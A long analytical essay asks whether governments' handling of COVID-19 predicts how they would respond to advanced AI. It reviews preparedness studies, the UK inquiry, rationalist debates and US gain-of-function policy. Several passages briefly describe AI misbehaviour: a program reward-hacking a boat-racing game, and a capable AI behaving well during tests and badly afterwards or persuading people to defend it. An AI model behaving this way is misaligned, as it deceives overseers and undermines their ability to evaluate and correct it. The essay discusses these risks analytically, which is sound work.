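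Early studies found that countries with higher preparedness scores on the Global Health Security Index reported more COVID-19 deaths, partly because of timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per person in Britain and the larger European Union countries. The correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths. The virus had reached well-connected western Europe first and hit much of eastern Europe months later.

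In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied 177 countries up to September 2021. They looked separately at the share of people who caught the virus and the share of infected people who died, because a government may be good at preventing infections but bad at treating them. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude, season and income, and deaths per infection for factors such as age, obesity and smoking. Then they tested whether the remaining differences were related to 28 measures of preparation, health care, government and society. Neither the index nor the supply of hospital beds was associated with fewer infections or fewer deaths per infection.

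Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about the index. Several of them worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish it. They took IHME's excess deaths for 183 countries and divided each country's figure by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

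ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate at age *i* × number of people of age *i*)

This adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess mortality from +0.11 to −0.39, and the negative correlation persisted after an adjustment for income. But a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries. The United States was a clear exception, with the highest score in the world but a higher ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries.

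This result depends on whose death estimates one uses. When Ledesma and colleagues switched from IHME's estimates to those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They note that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, and that badly prepared countries tend to undercount deaths. But IHME had records of total deaths for only 74 countries and territories, and for the others it used a statistical model whose inputs included a measure of health-care quality. Countries with poor health care also tend to score badly on the index, so the model may have created part of the correlation.

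The studies also measured different things. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by deaths per infection. If good preparation cut each of these rates by 10 percent, it would cut deaths per person by 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Bollyky and his co-authors could have missed both 10 percent effects, especially since they tested many measures and used a strict standard of proof to avoid false positives.

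*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided modeled death counts by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship mostly disappeared within the groups of advanced and emerging economies. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher and had fewer excess deaths, so the overall relationship largely reflected the difference between rich and poorer countries. A modest benefit from preparation would be hard to detect with so few countries in each group, but the index was clearly a poor guide to which rich countries would do well.

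### Trust and state capacity

Bollyky and colleagues found that trust was more strongly associated with infections than anything else they tested. Infections were lower in countries where more people told pollsters that most people can be trusted, and in countries where more people trusted the government. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 40 percent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 percent. People who trust officials and neighbors may be more willing to stay home or get vaccinated, and among richer countries, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates.

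Trust between people is high where inequality and corruption are low, so the link between trust and lower infection rates may reflect the effects of a fairer society rather than of trust itself. Survey answers about trust in government are also hard to interpret in a dictatorship. China had the lowest estimated infection rate of any country in the study, about one person in 1,000. Chinese respondents report very high trust in their government, but some may be afraid to say anything else.

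The evidence on state capacity is also mixed. Bollyky and his co-authors found no association between ratings of government effectiveness and either outcome. In the data that Ledesma and colleagues used, the same kind of rating had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted excess mortality, stronger than that of the index as a whole. This rating is part of the index's risk environment category, which also covers inequality, infrastructure and public confidence. That category was the only one that still predicted lower mortality with the other two sets of death estimates, and one of two that did so in Jang's 59 countries. The general quality of a country's government and society therefore probably mattered more than its plans for a pandemic. The United States ranked only 30th of the 57 high-income countries on the risk environment, which may explain part of its poor result.

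Recent experience probably also mattered. In 2015 the coronavirus disease MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38, and the government then changed the law to let it authorize new tests quickly in an emergency. Reuters reported that on January 27, 2020, when the country had four known cases of COVID-19, officials called in test makers and promised them fast approval. They authorized the first company's test about a week later. The FDA had a similar legal power but relied on a single test from the CDC. New Zealand did well without a comparable outbreak to learn from, so such experience was not essential.

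### How Britain responded late

Britain had respected scientists, a national health service and the second-highest readiness score in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, has explained in detail why Britain still responded late. Its first report (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, July 2024) found that the country was badly prepared. Its second, *Module 2 Report* (November 2025), covered political decisions. In it, Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month."

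British ministers did not know how widely the virus was spreading because the country was doing too few tests. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the health department also gave them misleading assurances, and many people believed Britain was ready for a pandemic. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes a commentator who blamed "incompetence and over-optimism at the heart of government" for the weeks when the government dismissed warnings from China. Yet all four UK governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus.

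By March 13 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. The government advised people to avoid contact on March 16 and ordered a lockdown on March 23. Hallett concluded that by then ministers had no choice, but only because they had waited so long. She also thought that starting the advisory measures earlier might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

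The inquiry's most disputed claim is that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 1, or 48 percent of first-wave deaths. The figure comes from modeling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the inquiry had presented speculation as fact.

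The number is uncertain, but it implies only that infections roughly doubled during the week of delay, which is not an extreme assumption for an epidemic that had been doubling every few days. A more important limitation is that the count ends in July. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have caught the virus and died the following winter, before they could be vaccinated.

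The mistakes of autumn 2020 are harder to excuse, because by then the UK had better data and more tests. Scientists had predicted a second wave, but England relied on weak restrictions when a short lockdown in September or early October might have shortened or avoided the long one in November. Wales received advice on October 5 to tighten its rules but waited until October 23. Northern Ireland imposed four weeks of restrictions, although its advisers had asked for six. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The four governments faced the same health threat and received much of the same scientific advice, so the differences came partly from how ministers used that advice.

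All four then reacted too slowly when the more contagious Alpha variant appeared. But they had learned something by 2021, when they delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated before Delta spread. Britain had also started vaccinating before any other Western country. Its excess mortality for 2020–21 was close to that of France and Germany, so Hallett was judging Britain harshly against what it could have done, not against its neighbors.

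### The dispute over early responses

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, and LessWrong readers argued in the comments about what the pandemic showed. One commenter said that early responses had ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. He guessed that a good early response was only one to two standard deviations better than the median. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, between 2 and 16 percent of governments would do at least that well. That would be 4 to 31 of the world's roughly 195 countries, enough to show that a bad response is not inevitable.

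A critic replied that Taiwan was an outlier and mentioned its average IQ. National IQ figures are too unreliable to be strong evidence, and the original commenter had also cited Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland. Most of these are good examples. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had negative excess mortality in IHME's first estimates, and Vietnam was good at preventing infections. Czechia required masks early and had few deaths in the spring of 2020, but it later relaxed its measures and by early 2021 had one of the highest death rates in the world.

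Others disputed whether Australia had done well at all. One critic thought its lockdowns had done more harm than an uncontrolled epidemic would have. Defenders replied that life would not go on as normal in an uncontrolled epidemic, because frightened people stay home without being told to. An Australian commenter put the country's deaths at about 2,000 by the end of 2021, when it gave up on eliminating the virus, compared with a worst-case estimate of 300,000. He had also lived for more than a year and a half with almost no restrictions. Another commenter, who had lived in Queensland during the pandemic, said short lockdowns there gave contact tracers time to bring cases down to zero. But the government had also barred most citizens from leaving the country without permission, a harm that death counts do not measure.

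The critic's better argument was that a government willing to lock down regardless of the harm may have been right by accident, so a good result in one emergency would be weak evidence of good judgment in the next. However, Australia and New Zealand reopened once most adults were vaccinated, which suggests that their leaders were weighing the harms of lockdown to some extent, though critics reasonably complained that they took too long.

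The original commenter credited good early responses to technology, experience with SARS, the ability to do many things quickly, people's trust in institutions, and advisers who understood the problem and reached leaders when those leaders were frightened. He thought the right adviser could make even an American president's response fairly sane. The British record only partly supports his view of advisers, since ministers followed their scientists' advice in March 2020 but not that autumn. His opponents mainly replied that AI is a much harder problem than a virus.

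### Which governments matter for AI

Countries' results in the pandemic varied enough to refute the claim that governments are incompetent as a class. This is less reassuring for AI, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, and a sensible law in New Zealand would have little direct effect on them.

Suppose one government in six would respond well to dangerous AI, in line with the optimistic end of the commenter's guess. If safety required both the American and Chinese governments to respond well, and their responses were independent, the chance would be 1 in 36. If either one were enough, it would be 11 in 36, or about 31 percent. With thousands of independent governments, a few good ones would be almost certain, but they would not help if they had no power over the companies involved.

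One in six is also the wrong starting point for the United States and China, whose records are known. The United States had disastrous testing and high mortality, but it also ran Operation Warp Speed. In China, police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about the new disease. The government then suppressed the virus for almost three years with harsh restrictions. It abruptly lifted them in December 2022, and outside researchers estimated that more than a million people died within weeks. Both governments could make enormous efforts once their leaders had decided to act, but neither reliably acted early.

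Smaller countries still have some influence. Taiwan and South Korea, two of the best performers in the table, make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the memory they use. They could help enforce limits on AI, although both depend on American military protection and would find it hard to defy the US government. Governments also copy each other in a crisis, as many did with lockdowns, so a small country that found a workable policy early could influence larger ones.

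## The argument from the pandemic to AI

Many rationalists saw the pandemic as a preview of how governments would handle advanced AI. The news site Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (March 2020) made a similar comparison, treating the failure to prepare for COVID-19 as a bad sign for larger dangers. It discussed a new book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated a one-in-six chance this century of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's future.

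The argument is that governments handled the pandemic badly because of general weaknesses, not because of anything peculiar to viruses. On this view, AI will expose the same weaknesses and will probably be harder to deal with, so governments will mishandle it too, and work on AI policy is mostly wasted. The United States and Britain did handle the pandemic badly in early 2020, though Taiwan and South Korea did not. Most of the dispute is about the rest of the argument.

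### Krakovna on slow takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days, governments could do little, so their competence matters most in a slow takeoff lasting years. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with a more normal rate of about 3 percent, so people would live through enormous changes before the most powerful systems arrived.

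In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, questioned the expectation that a slow takeoff would be safer than a sudden jump. A slow takeoff should let institutions learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that they have a problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered equivalents of all three advantages and that most institutions had wasted them.

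On learning from experience, she compared earlier epidemics such as SARS to weaker AI systems. Governments had learned something from SARS, but COVID-19 differed from it, most importantly because people without symptoms could spread it. The most advanced AI may likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the old remedies fail. But her example also gives some reason for hope, because South Korea's experience with MERS helped it against a different virus.

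Krakovna's argument about warning signs is stronger. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it. Experts had also warned of such an outbreak for years. Since governments neglected cheap precautions against a well-understood danger, she saw little reason to expect them to handle an unfamiliar one better.

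Agreement that the virus was a serious threat also came late. In March 2020 people were still dismissing it as "just like the flu," and anyone who wanted to act early risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected agreement about the risks of AI to come late too, because people tend to decide that each new achievement isn't real intelligence, and they could go on doing so until the most dangerous systems had arrived.

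She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first. She called the post "fairly speculative" and acknowledged that rapid change might replace bad institutions with better ones. In a later comment, she wrote that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid canceling Christmas. But she thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice.

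*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, written almost six years after the pandemic began, criticizes governments for never carrying out their plans to prepare for the next one. Both observations can be true, since officials got better while the emergency lasted and lost interest when it ended, as they had after SARS. With AI, a steady series of minor failures would keep officials in practice, but a single scare followed by ten quiet years probably would not.

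### Yudkowsky and Gwern

Yudkowsky discussed government in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. His basic prediction was that governments would not react to AI. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that any single government, such as the American or British one, would prepare for AI no better than such governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007. He was not sure the chance was above 50 percent for governments in general.

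This claim is narrower than "governments are hopeless" because it concerns preparation, not what governments do once a crisis has begun. The standard is also vague. The United States ranked first in the world for epidemic readiness in 2019, so a government could match that record on AI with large agencies, detailed plans and heavy spending, and still do badly in a crisis. And "over 50 percent" may leave a substantial chance that governments do better.

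Yudkowsky then asked what rule of thumb could have predicted that the FDA would stop hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests. The best he could find was that a government that does react will do so with "a flabbergasting level of incompetence," in some specific way that nobody can predict. This rule is hard to test because any blunder would fit it, and Yudkowsky devised it to explain a blunder he already knew about.

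Yudkowsky's rule, which he drew from one agency's mistake in February 2020, also fits the successes badly. The vaccine program had delivered hundreds of millions of doses by the time of his conversation with Ngo, yet he listed mRNA vaccines among the things that bureaucracy holds back. When Ngo asked what could have predicted the severe lockdowns of 2020, the largest thing that governments did that March, Yudkowsky replied that he had not foreseen them and "didn't even realize that was an option."

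Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom many rationalists read, made the comparison more forcefully. He called the pandemic "x-risk (existential risk) on easy mode." Respected people like Bill Gates had warned of a pandemic in detail. Everyone understood the idea of a plague, and history offered many examples. Preparation was cheap, the disaster took months to unfold, and some places stopped it with travel bans, contact tracing and homemade masks. Most of the world failed anyway, and Gwern thought the worst kind of AI disaster would offer none of these advantages.

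He added that, for human coordination, any takeoff quicker than several decades should count as fast. The vaccine program and South Korea's early testing show that this goes too far. Governments often went years without acting on pandemics in general, but some moved within weeks once they decided to.

Gwern's comparison works as an argument from easy to hard. A student who fails basic algebra, for example, will probably fail calculus. But the inference holds only if both tests require the same skills, and stopping a virus requires some that slowing AI may not. In 2020 governments had to change the daily habits of nearly everyone, whereas to slow AI they might have to control only a few companies, at least at first.

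### How much they changed their minds

Few of the writers who mention the pandemic report that it greatly changed their view of government, though they often write as if it had. When one reader, the computer engineer Wei Dai, asked Krakovna directly, she replied that the response to COVID-19 was "a minor update" and had been only mildly surprising, given what she already thought of institutions. Dai had also been pessimistic before the pandemic, which mainly showed him in more detail how institutions fail.

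Yudkowsky did not say how much his view had changed, and Gwern wrote only that he "increasingly" thought institutions would be too slow. This does not make their opinions wrong, but it means that most of their pessimism came from somewhere else, such as their view of the FDA or their reading of public choice economics. Refuting the comparison with the pandemic is therefore not enough to refute their pessimism.

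Some people changed their minds in the other direction. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a LessWrong post from June 2020, collects predictions from that spring that had turned out too gloomy. On March 1, Wei Dai had expected 190 to 760 million deaths, with half the world infected. Later estimates of excess deaths are in the tens of millions. The error came partly from early data that greatly exaggerated how many patients would need a hospital. But the post argues that forecasters also underestimated how strongly people would react. British government advisers on behavior had doubted that the public would obey a lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected.

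The post's explanation is that people and governments plan badly but respond strongly once danger is close. In many places, people stayed home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell, which kept the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, near one. Most people eventually caught the virus, but the delay let many of them get vaccinated first.

Even a strong reaction can be insufficient. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others, and a lockdown reduces this to 0.7, a cut of 77 percent. If each patient would normally infect eight others, the same cut would leave 1.9, and the epidemic would keep growing. The post applies this to a slow AI takeoff, in which officials might ignore the danger for years and then suddenly restrict AI just before the crisis, or just after it was too late.

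A reader raised the better objection that people who stayed home in 2020 protected themselves, so they needed neither concern for others nor instructions from the government. Nobody can escape a dangerous AI system by declining to use it, so the voluntary caution that helped so much against the virus would do little against AI. Governments will probably have to supply more of the response themselves.

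### Shah's three differences

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, agreed that governments could have handled COVID-19 better but doubted that a slow takeoff would go the same way. He gave three reasons. The pandemic brought many new problems, such as disrupted supply chains, while the basic causes of misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would stay much the same as systems grew more powerful. Governments would have years rather than weeks to respond. And they could prevent dangerous AI from being used at all, whereas in a pandemic they could only limit the damage.

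Other LessWrong members disputed the point about new problems. They found it strange to expect fewer surprises from an unprecedented technology than from a virus, and they argued that governments had failed at ordinary, well-understood tasks. Shah conceded the second objection and edited his comment to say that governments had failed even at known problems, so the new ones could not excuse the response. The early American record supports this, since faulty test kits and mask shortages were not new kinds of problem.

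Shah kept the other two points. He estimated that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a danger that builds over years. Krakovna's best answer is that governments had years of warning about pandemics before 2020 and still did not prepare. Extra time helps only if something prompts officials to use it, and Shah himself noted that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes them decide quickly.

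Krakovna replied that governments can also prevent pandemics, for instance by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. This weakens Shah's contrast but doesn't eliminate it. A new virus can appear in any of thousands of places, but officials know where to look for the most capable AI because building it takes rare chips and a great deal of money.

Shah's hope also depends on lessons from weak AI applying to strong AI. One of his examples was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its makers rewarded it for points, and it sometimes circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. The example is useful beyond that game only if the lesson is that AI may pursue a reward and ignore the purpose behind it. On that reading, researchers met the problem years before it was dangerous. The participants did not settle how broadly people would draw such lessons,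 and the pandemic is not evidence either way.

They also disagreed about regulators. One of Shah's critics feared that an agency in charge of AI would behave as he thought the FDA did and use its power mainly to justify its existence. Shah said this did not match his impression of people who work on AI governance. He thought small groups working on a problem full time were unlikely to fail so badly by their own standards. But FDA officials were also working full time in February 2020, and they depended on what the CDC told them, so even capable staff could make a serious mistake if the CDC didn't give them the right information.

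### Barnett and Ngo

Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong contributor, thought the pandemic was more like a fast AI takeoff than the slow one Krakovna had compared it to. The virus appeared suddenly, when most people had not been thinking about pandemics. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. By contrast, it took months of careful analysis to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu.

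Another reader answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had provided plenty of warning. Krakovna accepted part of Barnett's point. She had first planned to compare the pandemic to a takeoff lasting months, and she still thought the events of 2020 fitted that best. For a slow takeoff, she thought the better evidence was how little governments had prepared before 2020. This correction usefully separates the testing failure from the years of neglect. Critics of government usually cite the testing failure, but it is weak evidence of what officials would do with several years' notice.

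Krakovna also doubted that seeing AI in daily life would make people see its dangers. If every home had a robot, some people would start to worry about more powerful systems, but others would say their own robot was not trying to take over the world. Barnett was probably right that people will notice AI's effects, but they may still not recognize what a much stronger system could do.

Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the pandemic might instead have shown that governments will accept enormous losses to restrict new technology that carries even a small risk of great harm. If so, they might restrict AI too. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He thought Ngo had described a massive failure in just the way that would make it the right response next time.

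Yudkowsky also objected that hospital virus tests were an established technology, and that governments so afraid of new technology should have banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Ngo replied that he was only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the most pessimistic interpretation, not making a forecast. He later pointed to resistance to nuclear power and genetic engineering as further evidence of wariness. He also said that opponents of gain-of-function research had once won a ban, but that it did not last.

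Ngo's reading fits vaccines better than tests, as the FDA's two-month safety rule and the European suspensions of AstraZeneca's vaccine show. But vaccines can't be sold without permission, and blame asymmetry works against a new drug because an official has to sign the approval. Where companies can release AI without asking anyone, no official has to take responsibility for the release, and the same fear of blame may lead officials to do nothing.

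### Where AI may be harder

The pandemic was an easier problem than AI in several ways that these replies leave out. No large industry profited from spreading the virus. Restaurants and airlines lost money from restrictions, and some lobbied against them, but both industries stood to gain if COVID-19 disappeared. AI companies, by contrast, sell the product that may be dangerous. Olson's and Stigler's theories predict that such companies will work hard to shape the rules.

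Harm from AI may also be less visible than the deaths that pushed governments to act in 2020. An AI system could become dangerous without killing anyone first, or its harms could be hard to trace to it. By the logic of blame asymmetry, governments could then fail to act for years.

Unlike a virus, which can mutate but can't plan, a sufficiently capable AI might behave well during tests and badly afterward, or persuade people to defend it. Wei Dai expected that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous system would easily find human allies. The public split over masks and vaccines during COVID-19 even though the virus could not deliberately influence anyone.

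A participant in the argument over Christiano's list made a similar case. He wrote that people can understand how a virus spreads, and that good masks and closed borders are much cheaper than anything comparable for AI. The commenter who had defended the better governments replied that policymakers were often badly confused about exponential growth, even a year into the pandemic. He added that COVID-19 never threatened states themselves, and that some states gained power from it. He suggested that leaders might take AI more seriously than they took the virus if they came to see AI as a threat to their own rule.

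| Feature | COVID-19 | Advanced AI | Prospects for government compared with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Weeks, after years of general warnings | Years, if takeoff is slow | Better |
| Whose behavior must change | Nearly everyone's | A few companies', at least at first | Better |
| Threat to states | Low | Possibly high | Better |
| Earlier experience | SARS, MERS, influenza | Failures of weaker AI | Unclear |
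| Industry that profits from the danger | None of any size | Large and rich | Worse |
| Visible harm | Daily death counts | Perhaps little until late | Worse |
| Ability to adapt | Mutation | Possibly deception and persuasion | Worse |
| Known remedies | Distancing, masks, vaccines | No proven method for very capable systems | Worse |

The table shows that AI is not harder than the pandemic in every respect. But counting rows can't settle which is harder overall, because a single difference could outweigh all the others. The extra time disappears if takeoff is fast, and companies' wealth may matter less if they need government permission to build the largest systems.

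### Putting numbers on the change

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how far one failure should move someone. Suppose a person starts with a 50 percent belief that governments are generally incompetent. She thinks that an incompetent government would fail in a pandemic with probability 0.9, and a competent one with probability 0.4, since pandemics are hard. After seeing a failure, her belief should be

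(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 = 69 percent

She then sees a success like the vaccine program. She thinks an incompetent government would manage this with probability 0.2 and a competent one with probability 0.6. Her belief falls to

(0.69 × 0.2) / (0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.6) = 43 percent

She ends up slightly more favorable to government than when she started. These numbers are invented, and someone who thought the vaccine program owed more to luck would move back less. But someone who counts the failure and ignores the success will end up at 69 percent, when the evidence as a whole supports 43 percent.

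| Starting belief that governments are incompetent | After the failure | After the failure and the success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 50% | 69% | 43% |
| 80% | 90% | 75% |

The bottom row may explain why Krakovna changed her mind so little. Someone who already expects failure learns less from seeing one.

The calculation assumes that, whether or not the government is competent, failing to contain the virus did not change its chance of succeeding with vaccines. This is doubtful, because the failure led to mass deaths, which gave leaders a strong reason to pay for vaccines. Suppose the pressure after such a failure gives even an incompetent government a 0.4 probability of managing the vaccine program. The success is then weaker evidence of competence, and her belief falls only to 60 percent.

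Independence matters even more when someone counts several failures as evidence. If she treats the CDC's faulty kit, the FDA's rule on tests, the narrow testing criteria, the mask advice and the slow lockdowns as five independent and equally informative failures, her belief rises from 50 to 98 percent. But these failures happened within weeks of each other in one country, and several had common causes. The FDA's rule did so much damage partly because the CDC's kit didn't work. If the five together are only as informative as two independent failures, her belief rises to 84 percent. A list that someone compiled to make a point is even weaker evidence.

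None of these figures is the chance that governments will mishandle AI. That requires a further estimate of how much general competence matters for AI in particular. Suppose an incompetent government would mishandle AI with probability 0.8 and a competent one with probability 0.5. The chance of a bad response is then

0.5 + 0.3 × (probability that governments are incompetent)

At the starting belief of 50 percent, her forecast for AI is 65 percent. It is 71 percent after the pandemic failure and 63 percent after the vaccine success. The pandemic failure changes her opinion of government by 19 points and her forecast for AI by 6.

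The discount grows if AI is very hard to handle. Suppose that even a competent government would fail with probability 0.9 and an incompetent one with probability 0.95. The forecast probability of failure is then at least 90 percent whatever happened in 2020, and the pandemic can change it by only a percentage point or so. Gwern's comparison therefore supports pessimism differently from the usual citation of COVID-19, because the more strongly someone believes that AI is far harder to handle than a virus, the less her conclusion depends on the pandemic.

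### From bad government to useless policy work

Some writers gave up on policy. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a LessWrong post written late in the pandemic, argues that people should usually expect the median outcome of a crisis. It concludes that policy is useless for aligning advanced AI unless governments become far more competent. It also says that rationalists worry too much about the worst outcomes, so its reasoning is not simply pessimistic.

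A reader objected that the median AI outcome might be human extinction. If 97 of 100 possible futures end that way, it makes sense to work for the other three. The objection is sound, and it applies to governments too. The median country did poorly in 2020, but a few did very well, and policy work is meant to change what a government would otherwise do.

The step also confuses how well governments will perform with how far advice can improve their performance. A campaign that lowers the chance of a bad response from 71 to 70 percent does as much good as one that lowers it from 31 to 30. Incompetence makes policy work useless only if officials ignore advice or can't carry it out. British ministers had a mixed record of taking advice in 2020.

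If governments plan badly but react strongly, it may be worth preparing policies before a crisis rather than giving up. A reader of *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* suggested that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever respectable proposals are available, so previously ignored policy research can suddenly matter. The vaccine program partly fits this, because the White House economists had published their report on faster vaccines eight months before it began. South Korea's testing law had also been ready for years. Such work helps only if the crisis leaves time to use it, and another reader doubted that it would. He expected last-minute limits on AI to hold for a few years at most before better algorithms let developers do the same with less computing power.

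## Whether governments act after a warning

People who doubt that governments will prepare for dangerous AI often hope that governments will act after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that the pandemic had already tested this hope and that governments had failed.

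### Soares's test

Early in 2021, Soares advised effective altruists to do everything they could to improve how governments handle biological risks, as practice for AI. He proposed gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, as the test case. He reasoned that if a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people could not lead to a ban on such experiments, a smaller AI disaster would not get countries to cooperate on AI.

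Gain-of-function research looked like an easier problem than AI. Governments pay for much of it, and hardly anyone makes money from it. Soares described its supporters as half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool and might be helpful. AI has enormous companies behind it, and the case that it is dangerous is more abstract. Yet by 2022, he wrote, effective altruists had achieved "approximately nothing" on gain-of-function research. There was no global ban, and the US government was still funding risky experiments and spending little on useful defenses.

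Soares had some sympathy for the view that effective altruists had failed because their advisers were too junior, and that the same people would have more influence in twenty years. But he thought anyone relying on this view had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more persuasive in 2041 than in 2021.

Some readers replied with examples of governments acting. The United States responded forcefully to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before any disaster occurred, officials also dealt with the Y2K bug, a flaw that threatened to disrupt computers at the start of 2000, and set up programs to track asteroids. These examples show that governments sometimes respond to danger, but they are less encouraging about AI, because no industry profits from asteroids, and companies wanted their own computers to keep working in 2000.

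Another reader argued that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. For instance, states have much stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than gain-of-function research, but only a few have built them.

Others doubted that anyone had tried very hard. Soares had mentioned a "valiant effort" without naming any campaigns. One commenter did describe a defeat, saying that about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill because there was no public campaign and the administration was unwilling to press congressional leaders. A policy worker in Britain had the opposite experience from Soares's and came away from the pandemic thinking that influencing policy was easy and that too few people were trying to do it.

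A failed campaign is stronger evidence that outsiders can't influence policy when more effort went into it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that outsiders can influence policy on biological risks. If they can, a serious campaign has a 50 percent chance of winning something within two years, and a feeble one has a 10 percent chance. If they can't, either kind has a 2 percent chance of winning by luck. The person's belief should fall from 50 to 34 percent if a serious campaign fails, but only to 48 percent if a feeble one does.

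Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, defended a narrower version of the argument. He wrote that Soares thought AI was so difficult that a government would have to perform better than any government ever had, not that governments fail at everything. In Soares's view, the pandemic was probably the last good chance to find out whether effective altruists could bring about such an improvement, and since they had not, their plans for AI should not depend on one. Bensinger added that small improvements might still help, and that Soares placed more of his hope in companies.

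The examples of Y2K and asteroids don't refute this version, because neither problem was as hard as Soares expects AI to be. But this version depends even more on how much people had tried, since a campaign that barely happened can't show how far outsiders can improve a government. Two years is also a short test, and another commenter noted that activists in other fields expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform.

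### Gain-of-function rules before the pandemic

The United States had restricted gain-of-function research before COVID-19, in response to much smaller scares. In 2014, staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, according to The Verge Today (2017).

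Officials applied it loosely. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in mid-2016 an NIH committee discussed whether proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, then let them go ahead without looking much deeper. The article comes from U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research.

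When the pause ended, a panel at HHS took over reviewing the riskiest projects. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy that clarified which experiments needed this review, but the NIH and other funding agencies still decided which of their own projects to send for review.

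### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that called for a stricter replacement within 120 days. On May 7, the NIH withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to its *Implementation Update*. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) that, as of May 9, no other federal agency had told researchers what to do.

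In June the NIH said it would end its support for such work in "countries of concern," such as China, and suspend the rest until the new policy was in place. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that researchers had 13 days to identify their own projects. The agency suspended 40 of them in July. Britschgi notes that many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public, while almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of the research, said NIH staff in charge of virology grants had not reported their projects. He was not a neutral observer, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason why a list of dangerous experiments would leave out most of virology.

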